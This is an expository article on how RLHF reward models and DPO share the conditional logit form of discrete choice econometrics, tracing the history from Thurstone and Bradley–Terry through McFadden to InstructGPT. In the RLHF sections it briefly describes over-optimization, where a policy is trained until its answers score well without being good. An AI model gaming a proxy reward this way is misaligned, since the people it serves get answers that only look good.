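# Discrete Choice Econometrics and AI Reward Models

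## Background: models of choice in economics and in AI training

Discrete choice models are statistical models of how people pick one option from a limited set, such as the bus or the car for a trip to work. Economists have used them since the 1970s to forecast demand and to value public projects. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, use a model of the same mathematical form when they train a system on human judgments about which of two answers is better. The fitted model, called a reward model, is usually a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt.

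### How comparisons train a language model

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

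The method suits goals that nobody knows how to write down. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single practice run. A formula for a good reply would be hard to write, but most people can say which of the two they would rather receive.

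An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The resulting record holds the prompt, both answers and the pick, but usually not the annotator's reasons. Developers gather many such records and adjust the reward model until the answers that annotators picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The wider the gap between two answers' scores, the larger the share of people the model predicts will pick the higher-scoring one, from about half to nearly all. Because the model takes text as its input, it can also score answers that no annotator has seen, and the last step of the pipeline depends on this.

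In reinforcement learning terms, the language model in that last step is the policy. Training raises the policy's average score minus a penalty that grows as its answers move away from those of the starting model. The penalty is there because the score is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective". If training pushes the policy too hard toward a high score, its answers score well but are not good, a failure known as over-optimization. RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models. Other stages teach the question-and-answer format or reward correct solutions to problems that a program can check. Comparisons are used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

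### The random utility model

The model that economists and AI developers share starts from a simple account of a choice. Suppose a commuter can drive alone, share a car or take the bus. Each option has a utility, a number for how much the commuter values it, and the commuter takes the option with the highest utility. The analyst cannot observe everything that enters into that number and so splits it in two. Systematic utility is the part that depends on things the analyst has recorded, such as the travel time, the fare and the commuter's income. Noise is everything else, from a sore knee to a grudge against one bus line. The options open to the commuter make up the choice set. The probability that the commuter chooses option *i* from choice set *C* is then

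P(i | C) = Pr( Vᵢ + εᵢ ≥ Vⱼ + εⱼ for every j in C )

where V stands for systematic utility and ε for noise. To get numbers out of this formula the analyst has to assume a probability distribution for the noise. One convenient assumption leads to the logit model, in which the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its systematic utility.

The formula represents tastes as weights. A commuter who hates waiting has a large negative weight on minutes at the bus stop, and one who is short of money has a large negative weight on the fare. If an analyst gives everyone the same weights, the differences between people become part of the noise.

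The noise can be interpreted in two ways. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for that year's economics prize, psychologists treated the individual's choice as random in itself. McFadden, the economist who did most to build the field, treated each person's choice as determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know. McFadden observed in his survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that the two interpretations are formally equivalent. One person who draws a new utility function before every choice produces the same probabilities as a population of people with fixed but different utility functions who each choose once. Economists welcomed the equivalence because it let them borrow a psychological model without giving up the assumption that people know what they want. It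 also means that a 60–40 split between two answers may come from annotators who all found the choice close, or from two groups with firm and opposite views.

### From Thurstone to McFadden

The random utility model began in psychology, as a way to measure qualities for which there is no instrument. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone considered an observer who judges which of two handwriting specimens is better. The observer may judge the same pair differently on different occasions. Thurstone inferred that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The observer chooses the specimen that makes the higher impression at that moment, so the share of comparisons one specimen wins gives the distance between the two most common values, relative to the size of the fluctuations.

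Thurstone soon applied the idea to moral judgments. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he listed nineteen offenses, from vagrancy to homicide, and asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious one in each of the 171 possible pairs. He reasoned that if 90 percent of the students call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55 percent call B worse than C, then A and B must lie further apart on the scale of seriousness than B and C do. The fitted scale implied that 83 percent of the students would rate seduction a worse offense than forgery, and 82 percent did. Other predictions missed by 6 to 9 percentage points. The scale also reversed one direct comparison, placing rape above homicide even though 56 percent of the students had called homicide more serious. This was possible because the scale values also drew on comparisons with the other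 seventeen offenses. Thurstone thought that unreliable data might explain the reversal.

Thurstone acknowledged a larger difficulty. His theory described one observer who judges the same pair hundreds of times, but his data came from hundreds of people who each judged it once. Applying the theory to these data requires assuming that the group's opinions cluster around a common value. He considered this safe provided that the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of the specimen.

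The choice model that AI developers use most often came from food research. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed that each item has a positive worth, and that the probability of its beating another item is its worth divided by the sum of both items' worths. An item with a worth of 3 beats an item with a worth of 1 three times out of four. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) acknowledged that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo seemed to have had the formula first, in 1929, for chess tournaments.

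Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, gave food technologists a practical case for asking tasters to compare pairs. When tasters give numerical scores, some use the whole scale and others keep to one part of it. He quoted a description of such scales as a "rubber yardstick". Tasters also tire quickly, and comparing two samples requires one qualitative decision and little memory. Bradley said then only that his model and Thurstone's "may be related". By 1982 he had written both in a common form, with a logistic curve in his model and a normal curve in Thurstone's, and he reported that they give very similar results in practice.

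One of the earliest data sets showed that such a model can hide disagreement between judges when their choices are pooled. Bradley and Terry had two judges taste roast pork from pigs on three different diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. In the counts Bradley gives, the first judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, while the second judge preferred it in seven of ten. Across both judges, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which suggests that diet made hardly any difference to the taste. A statistical test on the separate records showed that diet did make a difference, and that the two judges disagreed about its direction.

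In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the Bradley–Terry rule from pairs to choice sets of any size. He assumed that adding other options to a set does not change the odds between two options already in it, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. From this he deduced that the probability of choosing an option is its scale value divided by the sum of the scale values in the set. A year later Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block introduced economists to the work of Thurstone and Luce. They also proved that every model of Luce's kind can be derived from some random utility model, although, as McFadden noted, they showed that a suitable noise distribution exists without constructing one.

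In the mid-1960s, economists paid little attention to individual variation. McFadden (2000) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, that they applied their theory to data on whole markets and reasoned as if one representative consumer stood for everybody. When the data departed from the theory, they blamed measurement error. McFadden began instead with differences in people's tastes. At any given price, some people will choose the bus and others the car, with a tipping point in the distribution of tastes separating the two groups. A higher fare moves the tipping point, so the share of people who take the bus depends on prices and travel times in a way that economists can describe with theory and estimate from data.

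McFadden's central paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, circulated as a working paper in 1972 and appeared in print in 1974. Logit formulas for several options were already in use by then. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, McFadden's new contribution was to derive the formula from an economic theory of how a population chooses. There was also a practical gain, because a model in which utility depends on attributes such as time and cost lets an analyst calculate the utility of an option that does not exist yet. Thurstone's offenses and Bradley's diets each had a separate number, and those numbers could not be used to estimate a value for an item that nobody had compared.

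### The BART forecast

McFadden wanted a hard test of that last claim and found one in the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway then under construction in San Francisco. Transport planners usually used the gravity model, which divides a city into zones and takes the traffic between two zones to be proportional to their size and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) objects that adding up trips by zone loses the link between a person's circumstances, such as whether a car was available when the trip had to be made, and that person's choice. He also found gravity models very hard to use for predicting the effects of a rerouted bus line, let alone a new railway.

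McFadden's team surveyed individual travelers in 1972 and again, on a larger scale, in 1973. They fitted a choice model to the trips people were already making, used it to predict how many would switch to BART, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. The official 1973 forecast, loosely based on gravity calculations, gave BART about 15 percent of all work trips. McFadden's forecast was 6.3 percent, and the actual share was 6.2 percent. The official projections for total ridership were also too high. BART had expected 258,500 riders in 1975 but carried 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).

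| Travel to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Predicted minus actual, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The BART forecast is by far the most accurate in the table. The model underestimated driving alone by about four percentage points and overestimated the bus by nearly three. McFadden wrote that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so gave too little importance to reaching the station by car or bus. They had also expected more people to keep using the bus after BART opened than did. He thought later forecasters could do better by asking people what they would choose in carefully designed hypothetical situations. The episode is weaker evidence for the method's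 accuracy than the match of 6.3 and 6.2 suggests, but it does show that economists wanted weights on time, cost and convenience that would still hold when the choice set changed.

Economists also use the same weights to measure welfare, or how much better or worse off a change leaves people. An analyst who knows how travelers trade minutes against dollars can put a money value on a faster train. McFadden and two colleagues later used a discrete choice model of recreation in Alaska to estimate what the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had cost Alaskans.

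Reward modelers use the same mathematics to produce a score that a policy can be trained to raise. They seldom interpret the network's millions or billions of parameters, and they have no fare or travel time whose weight they need to know. Training a policy on the score changes which errors matter. McFadden's errors did little harm to his forecast for BART because his team only predicted a share of trips. Had planners used the model to design the system, its exaggerated estimate of people's willingness to walk would have led them to provide too few parking spaces and connecting buses. Policy training also acts on its model's errors. It makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them.

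## Why a reward model is a conditional logit

The logit formula comes from the random utility model plus one assumption about the noise. Take an annotator who compares two answers to a prompt. Let each answer's systematic utility be the reward model's score for it, written r, and suppose that the annotator perceives the score plus some noise ε. The annotator picks the first answer if r₁ + ε₁ is larger than r₂ + ε₂. The assumption is that ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below a number t is

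F(t) = exp(−exp(−t))

McFadden called this distribution the Weibull in his 1976 survey, Heckman (2023) calls it the Type I extreme value distribution in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, and papers on reward models usually call it the Gumbel distribution.

### From Gumbel noise to the logistic curve

Write d for the score gap r₁ − r₂, and suppose for a moment that the first answer's noise is exactly t. The first answer then wins if the second answer's noise is below t + d, which happens with probability exp(−exp(−(t + d))). To get the overall probability, multiply this by the density of the first noise at t, which is exp(−t) · exp(−exp(−t)), and integrate over every value of t:

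P(1 beats 2) = ∫ exp(−t) · exp( −exp(−t) · (1 + exp(−d)) ) dt

Substituting u = exp(−t) leaves the integral of exp(−u(1 + exp(−d))) from zero to infinity, and that has a simple answer:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The middle expression is the logistic function of the score gap, usually written σ(d). The expression on the right is the Bradley–Terry model, with each answer's worth equal to the exponential of its score.

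With more than two options, each additional rival adds one more exponential inside the brackets of the integral. The result is McFadden's conditional logit:

P(i | C) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ), summing over every option j in the choice set C

Teachers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, reach the same formula by comparing each option with the best of its rivals. This works because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, centered on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated utilities. Heckman lists two features that make the Gumbel distribution useful: this property and the fact that the difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution.

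Suppose a reward model scores three answers 2, 1 and 0.

| Answer | Score | Exponential of score | Probability of being picked from all three | Probability of beating the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.731 |
| Second | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | – |
| Third | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

The EPFL route combines the other two answers into one with a score of log(2.718 + 1), or 1.313. The first answer's score is 0.687 higher, and the logistic function of 0.687 is again 0.665. The ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is 2.718 whether or not the third answer is available. This property is Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which often does not hold when two options are nearly identical.

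Other assumptions about the noise produce other curves. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives (2026)* calls the curve a link function, which turns a difference in score into a probability of choice. Besides Thurstone's normal curve, McFadden lists an arctangent curve from the Cauchy distribution and a straight line from the uniform distribution.

Comparisons of pairs provide no direct evidence for Gumbel noise, because the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two noises to be logistic. For larger choice sets, McFadden proved in the early 1970s that if the noises are independent and identically distributed, Luce's rule holds only when they are Gumbel. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) raise a related worry about pairs in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The noise difference between answers one and three must equal the difference between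 one and two plus the difference between two and three, but the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. This problem does not arise when each answer has its own Gumbel noise, because the two differences then share the second answer's noise and are not independent.

### From likelihood to training loss

Econometricians usually fit a choice model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log-likelihood in McFadden's survey adds up, over all observed choices, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option chosen. For a choice between two answers, reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimize:

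loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

This is the standard loss for training a reward model. Machine learning researchers call it cross-entropy, and Sun and colleagues derive it by treating the task as classification, with "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better" as the two classes. Lambert derives it from the Bradley–Terry formula and also gives an algebraically identical version, log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), that appears in other papers.

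When the scores are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.313 if the annotator picks the first answer and 1.313 if the annotator picks the second. Training on a record changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator didn't pick. That probability is 0.269 when the annotator picks the first answer, which widens the gap, and 0.731 when the annotator picks the second, which narrows it. If 73 of 100 annotators pick the first answer, these changes cancel out at a gap of log(73/27), or 0.995. An econometrician would estimate the same utility difference from the same 100 records.

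### Attributes, features and weights

In a travel study, systematic utility is a weighted sum, β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …, where each z is an attribute such as travel time or cost and each β is its weight. The last layer of a reward model also computes a weighted sum. According to Lambert, a reward model usually runs the prompt and answer through a language model, takes the list of numbers computed at the final token, and passes it through one linear layer to get a score.

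| Part of the choice model | Travel study | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser | Commuter | Annotator |
| Circumstances common to all options | Income, home address | The prompt |
| Options | Car, carpool, bus | Two answers |
| Attributes | Travel time, fare | Numbers computed by the network |
| Weights | Coefficients on time and fare | Weights of the final linear layer |
| Systematic utility | Weighted sum of attributes | Score |

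The prompt has the same role in a reward model as income has in a travel study. *The Conditional Logit Model* (Rodríguez) describes a model whose explanatory variables can include attributes of the options, such as cost, and characteristics of the person choosing, such as income. A characteristic that adds the same amount to every option's utility has no effect on the choice. Income therefore matters only if it changes how the options compare, for example because richer commuters care less about the fare. Similarly, a prompt matters only because it makes one answer better than another.

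If developers freeze the network and train only the last layer, the reward model is a conditional logit in the strict sense. As Sun and colleagues point out, the statistician Springall wrote the Bradley–Terry score as a weighted sum of measured attributes in 1973, and fitting this version is logistic regression on the differences between two items' attributes. Developers usually train the whole network, so the attributes it computes change along with the weights.

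Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network is a smaller change than it looks. McFadden noted that the attributes in his formula could be complicated functions of the raw data, and that with enough suitable terms the weighted sum can approximate any smooth utility function. The larger change is that a network learns its features from text and adjusts them to fit the comparisons, whereas an econometrician chooses them by hand, for example by deciding that walking time belongs in the model.

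Features are also why "conditional logit" describes a reward model better than "Bradley–Terry", the name developers use. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a separate score. This works for Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which people compare answers from two language models at a time, because each model appears in many comparisons. In the data that Sun and colleagues cite, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modeling, each item is a prompt paired with an answer and typically appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as items. Estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons, so a reward model can be fitted only because answers have features in common.

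Learned features make estimation harder. McFadden reported that with fixed attributes, the logit log-likelihood is strictly concave in the weights, so it has at most one peak, which a computer program can find efficiently. A network's loss lacks the equivalent shape, and Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss. They prove that the predicted probabilities still approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that utility varies smoothly with a fixed set of features and training gets close enough to the minimum. The guaranteed rate of convergence slows as the number of features rises, so the result offers limited reassurance for language models that use thousands.

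### Rankings

Annotators sometimes rank several answers instead of choosing between two. The logit model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the ranking first, second, third is

0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model, and economists call it the rank-ordered logit, or the "exploded" logit because it splits one ranking of K options into K − 1 choices. With independent Gumbel noise, the probability of the ranking is exactly the product of the probabilities of those choices, because learning that the first answer came top does not change the 0.731 probability that the second beats the third. Normal noise does not have this property.

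Developers can also split a ranking into all of its pairs and apply the ordinary two-answer loss, but this is a different statistical model because it treats the three pairs from one ranking as separate judgments. At the scores above, three separate judgments would form a circle about 13 percent of the time, with the first answer beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first, or the reverse. The exploded logit gives circles no probability because a ranking cannot contain one.

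### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method, DPO for short, that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the usual goal of policy training, the average score minus a penalty for drifting. Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that the starting model, or reference, gives answer y to prompt x, and let β now stand for the strength of the penalty. If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

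π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. This is a conditional logit too, with every possible answer in the choice set and a utility of r/β + log π_ref. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, place it among the economists' "perturbed utility" models, in which a decision maker weighs expected reward against a cost of departing from a default. They also point out the practical obstacle, which is that an exact calculation requires the full menu of options. For a language model the menu is every text it could write, so nobody can compute Z(x).

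Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the score:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. An annotator's choice depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with a scaled log ratio in place of each score:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β · log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

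Suppose that only three answers are possible, that β is 1, and that the reference produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Answer | Score | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| Second | 1 | 0.300 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| Third | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |

Each log ratio is the original score minus 1.027, the logarithm of Z. The gaps between them are still 1, so the model's predictions about annotators are unchanged.

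DPO's scores are not comparable across prompts because the constant differs between them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example of choosing whether to keep or replace an engine, with the engine's mileage in place of the prompt. Keeping the engine is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, but DPO's formula recovers scores of 0.239 and 0.301, which reverses the order. Within each mileage level, the formula recovers the difference between keeping and replacing exactly.

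Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, scaled log ratios can represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry model can. Their training step also resembles the logit's. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger when the model had given more probability to the wrong outcome. When they removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

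The annotator's logit and the policy's logit can have different noise levels. In the example, if β were 1 and the reference gave all three answers equal probability, the best policy would write them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, as often as annotators would choose them. If β were 0.1, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds between two answers by about 22,000. A travel forecaster wants to reproduce the shares in which people choose, but developers of language models often do not. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which nobody would want a language model to assert in half of its answers on the subject.

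### Two readings of the noise

The derivation holds regardless of where the noise comes from. McFadden's two interpretations, changing utilities within one person and fixed differences between people, both have counterparts in reward modeling. Sun and colleagues first assume that each annotator is perfectly consistent and judges an answer by its true score plus a personal bias, so the randomness comes entirely from which annotator gets the question. They add that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in the act of comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning (2026)* combines the two, giving each annotator a separate utility function and adding Gumbel noise to it.

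Showing an annotator the same pair of answers twice would distinguish the two readings. With scores of 2 and 1, both predict that 73.1 percent of single judgments favor the first answer. But a person who sees the pair again will always repeat the earlier pick if their utilities are fixed, and only 61 percent of the time if they draw fresh noise for each judgment. A data set with one judgment per pair and no record of who made it fits both readings equally well.

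The population reading also requires the Gumbel noises to be independent, so an annotator's bias toward one answer must carry no information about that annotator's bias toward any other. An annotator who dislikes long answers will probably dislike many of them, which breaks the assumption.

McFadden did not think the equivalence settled which account was true. He thought the analysis might rest on "sounder behavioral ground" if it assumed randomness within each person. He also suggested that a mixture of the two might describe people well, and he wanted researchers to measure how much of the variation lay within individuals and how much between them. Without that measurement, an analyst can mistake a lasting taste for an effect of earlier choices on later ones.

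### Where the equivalence stops

The equivalence applies to reward models trained on comparisons, which Lambert describes as the most common kind. Some developers use outcome reward models for reasoning tasks. These models learn from labels that mark an answer as correct or incorrect. Their loss is also a cross-entropy, but it is computed on one answer at a time. The labels don't record a choice between options, so the score is the log-odds that the answer is correct, not a utility.

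Even for comparisons, developers train on the likelihood but stop before maximizing it. Lambert reports that they usually make only one pass over the data, because further passes cause the network to overfit. An econometrician fitting a handful of weights continues until the likelihood stops rising, then reports each weight with a margin of error. A weight on travel time also has units, because the analyst measured travel time in minutes. The weights in a reward model's last layer would mean little even with margins of error, because the network could rescale or mix its features and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any score.

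Sharing a formula with the conditional logit does not make a reward model's score a measure of how well off people are. Rawat traces DPO back to McFadden's logit, but argues that a learned reward supports conclusions about welfare only if it has a structural interpretation, meaning that its parts correspond to something in the choosers' actual preferences. The comparisons reveal differences between scores, and only for the kinds of answers that annotators saw. Policy training can then move the language model toward other kinds of answers, whose scores depend on how the reward model extrapolates.

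## How the logit model reached language-model training

McFadden published his conditional logit in 1974, and in 2019 researchers at OpenAI used the same formula to train a language model on human choices. The papers that brought the formula into AI training credit psychologists, statisticians, search engineers and a chess rating system, and none cites McFadden.

### What the founding papers cite

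The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. A network assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, and the logistic formula turned the clips' total rewards into the probability of each answer.

Christiano and colleagues attributed this formula to Bradley and Terry. They also described it as a special case of a choice rule named after Luce and another psychologist, Roger Shepard, and compared rewards to Elo ratings, which are used to predict who will win a chess game. They modified the formula by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The predicted probability of a choice therefore never exceeds 95 percent.

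Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their labelers picked the best of four passages, because reading the prompt takes time and a larger choice set makes better use of that time. Their loss comes from McFadden's formula with four options. They cite Christiano and colleagues for the procedure, and their reference list includes neither Bradley and Terry nor Luce.

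A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to comparing pairs of outputs and traced their reward model to a different origin, "learning to rank", a field in which engineers train search engines to order results using people's ratings or clicks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the loss from Stiennon and colleagues to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They cite no older source for the choice model.

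InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into every possible pair of answers, up to 36 pairs. When they shuffled these pairs into one large data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together. An economist would probably have tried the exploded logit, which turns a ranking of nine answers into eight successive choices.

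Rafailov and colleagues brought back the older names in their 2023 paper on DPO, which cites Bradley and Terry, Luce, and Robin Plackett, the statistician who published the ranking model in 1975. They also acknowledge that choices leave part of the reward undetermined. On this point they cite Plackett and a 2022 machine learning paper, not the large econometrics literature on such problems.

None of the five reference lists includes McFadden. The first four also omit Kenneth Train, an economist who wrote a standard textbook on discrete choice.

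### Direct descent or common ancestry

These citations fit an account in which economists and AI researchers separately took their choice models from the line of work that runs through Thurstone and Luce. McFadden wrote in 1976 that problems such as the choice of an occupation had led economists to "rediscover or translate" models from psychology and statistics. His own proof about Gumbel noise followed one by the psychologist Anthony Marley, which Luce and Patrick Suppes had reported in 1965. AI researchers also did not need economics to replace separate scores with scores based on features, since Springall's version of the Bradley–Terry model, which does this, came from statistics.

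The alternative account is that the logit model came to language-model training directly from econometrics. The mathematics supports this account, and McFadden's use of the model to predict demand for a railway that did not yet exist resembles how a reward model scores a new answer. Some recent teaching material also presents the subject this way. Zeng and colleagues derive the reward model from random utility and say that choice models were first used for judgments of perceptual stimuli and for urban transport. Stanford's online book on machine learning from human preferences includes McFadden's econometrics among the field's foundations, alongside Thurstone's and Luce's work.

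But this material came after the method was established, so it is weak evidence of where the method came from. Some of it also gets the history wrong. The Stanford book says Bradley and Terry introduced their model to rank chess players, but they were studying food. *Human Preference Models*, a lecture by the Stanford computer scientist Koyejo, lists the title of McFadden's conditional logit paper under Luce's name and dates it to 1959.

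Citations are also limited evidence, because researchers do not cite everything they have learned. Still, nothing in the five papers points to econometrics as a source. Thurstone and Luce have a good claim to be ancestors of the reward model, while econometrics looks more like a cousin. The econometric literature is better described as neglected, but only in the sense that the founding papers did not use it. They show no sign that anyone considered the economists' tools and rejected them.

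### A second connection, through sequences of choices

Economists, like reinforcement learning researchers, also study decisions that affect later ones. In 1987 the economist John Rust published a study of Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. A new engine costs money now but reduces the risk of a breakdown later. Rust wanted to infer from Zurcher's decisions how he weighed these costs.

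Rust's model is known as dynamic discrete choice. It is a conditional logit in which the utility of an action includes the value of the situation it leads to. Let s be the current state, such as the engine's mileage, and a an action. Then, up to a constant,

P(a | s) = exp(v(s, a)) / Σ exp(v(s, a′)), summing over every available action a′

v(s, a) = u(s, a) + δ · E[ V(s′) ], where V(s′) = log Σ exp(v(s′, a′))

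Here u is the immediate utility, s′ is the next state, E is an average over possible next states, and δ is a discount factor that makes the future count for less. V is the value of being in a state and choosing well from then on.

Computer scientists arrived at a closely related model through inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward function from observed behavior. Many reward functions can explain the same behavior. To choose among them, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008 and applied it to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The method finds the probability distribution over routes that matches the average features of the routes people took, such as time on highways, and is otherwise as spread out as possible. When each action has a known result, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential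 of its total reward.

Rust's model gives the same formula if there is no discounting and each action leads to a known state. The probability of each step is then exp(u(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)). Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels the values of the intermediate states and leaves the exponential of the route's total utility divided by a constant. The route is therefore a single option in a very large conditional logit. Christiano and colleagues' formula for video clips has the same form, with only two routes in the choice set.

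"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) explains why it didn't use inverse reinforcement learning, which requires someone to demonstrate the task. People can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot that has many joints and a body unlike their own, but they can still tell which of two clips of the robot looks better.

Economists had noticed the connection by the early 2020s. Rawat cites a 2020 article that compares inverse reinforcement learning with the estimation of economic models, and a 2021 survey that covers its roots in dynamic discrete choice. The two fields now share some authors. Rust and Rawat wrote a 2026 survey on inferring preferences from behavior. Stefano Ermon, who co-wrote the DPO paper, also co-wrote the 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, which links language-model training to both discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning.

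### Why the toolkit stayed behind

By 2017, econometricians had extended the logit with the nested logit for similar options, the mixed logit and latent class models for differences in taste, and methods for panel data. They also used it to estimate willingness to pay and to measure welfare with the logsum. The founding papers on reward modeling used none of this work.

One reason is that AI researchers wanted predictions they could train on. Rawat contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where the main task is to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, where the task is to act in it. An economist who studies demand wants to recover people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a reward model that could predict which answer a labeler would pick. In their tests, it was right 72.4 percent of the time for labelers whose choices it had trained on and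 69.6 percent for labelers it had not seen.

They also had no list of attributes to put weights on. Earlier researchers had assumed that reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues could have done something similar for their robots, because the true rewards in those tasks were simple polynomials of measured quantities such as position and speed. They acknowledged this in a footnote but used a neural network so that the same method would work when the reward was more complicated. The network's input was the screen image in the Atari games and text in the later papers.

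Christiano and colleagues' contractors also had no money at stake in their choices, so there was no price of the kind transport economists use to value a faster trip. Their instructions sometimes ruled out trade-offs. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot moved farther to the right and to consider its height only if the two clips were roughly tied. This rule sets no rate at which height can make up for distance. The paper does report what an experiment cost, about $25 for computing and $36 for human labor on an Atari game.

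The last reason is that the researchers treated annotators as interchangeable. Christiano and colleagues stored each comparison as two clips and a judgment, without the annotator's identity. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on the best of four texts only about 60 percent of the time, and with their hired labelers 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another. They saw this mainly as a data quality problem. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labelers to share the researchers' judgment, and raised agreement between labelers and researchers to 77 percent on pairs, slightly higher than the researchers' 73 percent agreement with each other.

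Ouyang and colleagues recorded who labeled what, since they could divide their labelers into five groups and test the reward model on each group in turn, but they did not use this information in the loss. To save money, they had only one person label most comparisons. They warned that following the average labeler may be wrong when people disagree, for example about text that mainly affects a minority group. An econometrician would have recognized this problem, but the paper lists it as a limitation to address in later work.

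### How much was lost

The simplest argument that little was lost by pooling is that the method worked. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Labelers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This supports pooling somewhat, but the new labelers came from the same two contracting companies, so the comparison was a weak test of how much tastes vary across the public.

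Sun and colleagues offer a more theoretical defense, arguing that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly because its purpose is to identify good ones. Any transformation of the reward that preserves the ranking is therefore good enough, and they add that an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley–Terry model. If they are right, reward models don't need much of what econometricians do to give utility a meaningful scale.

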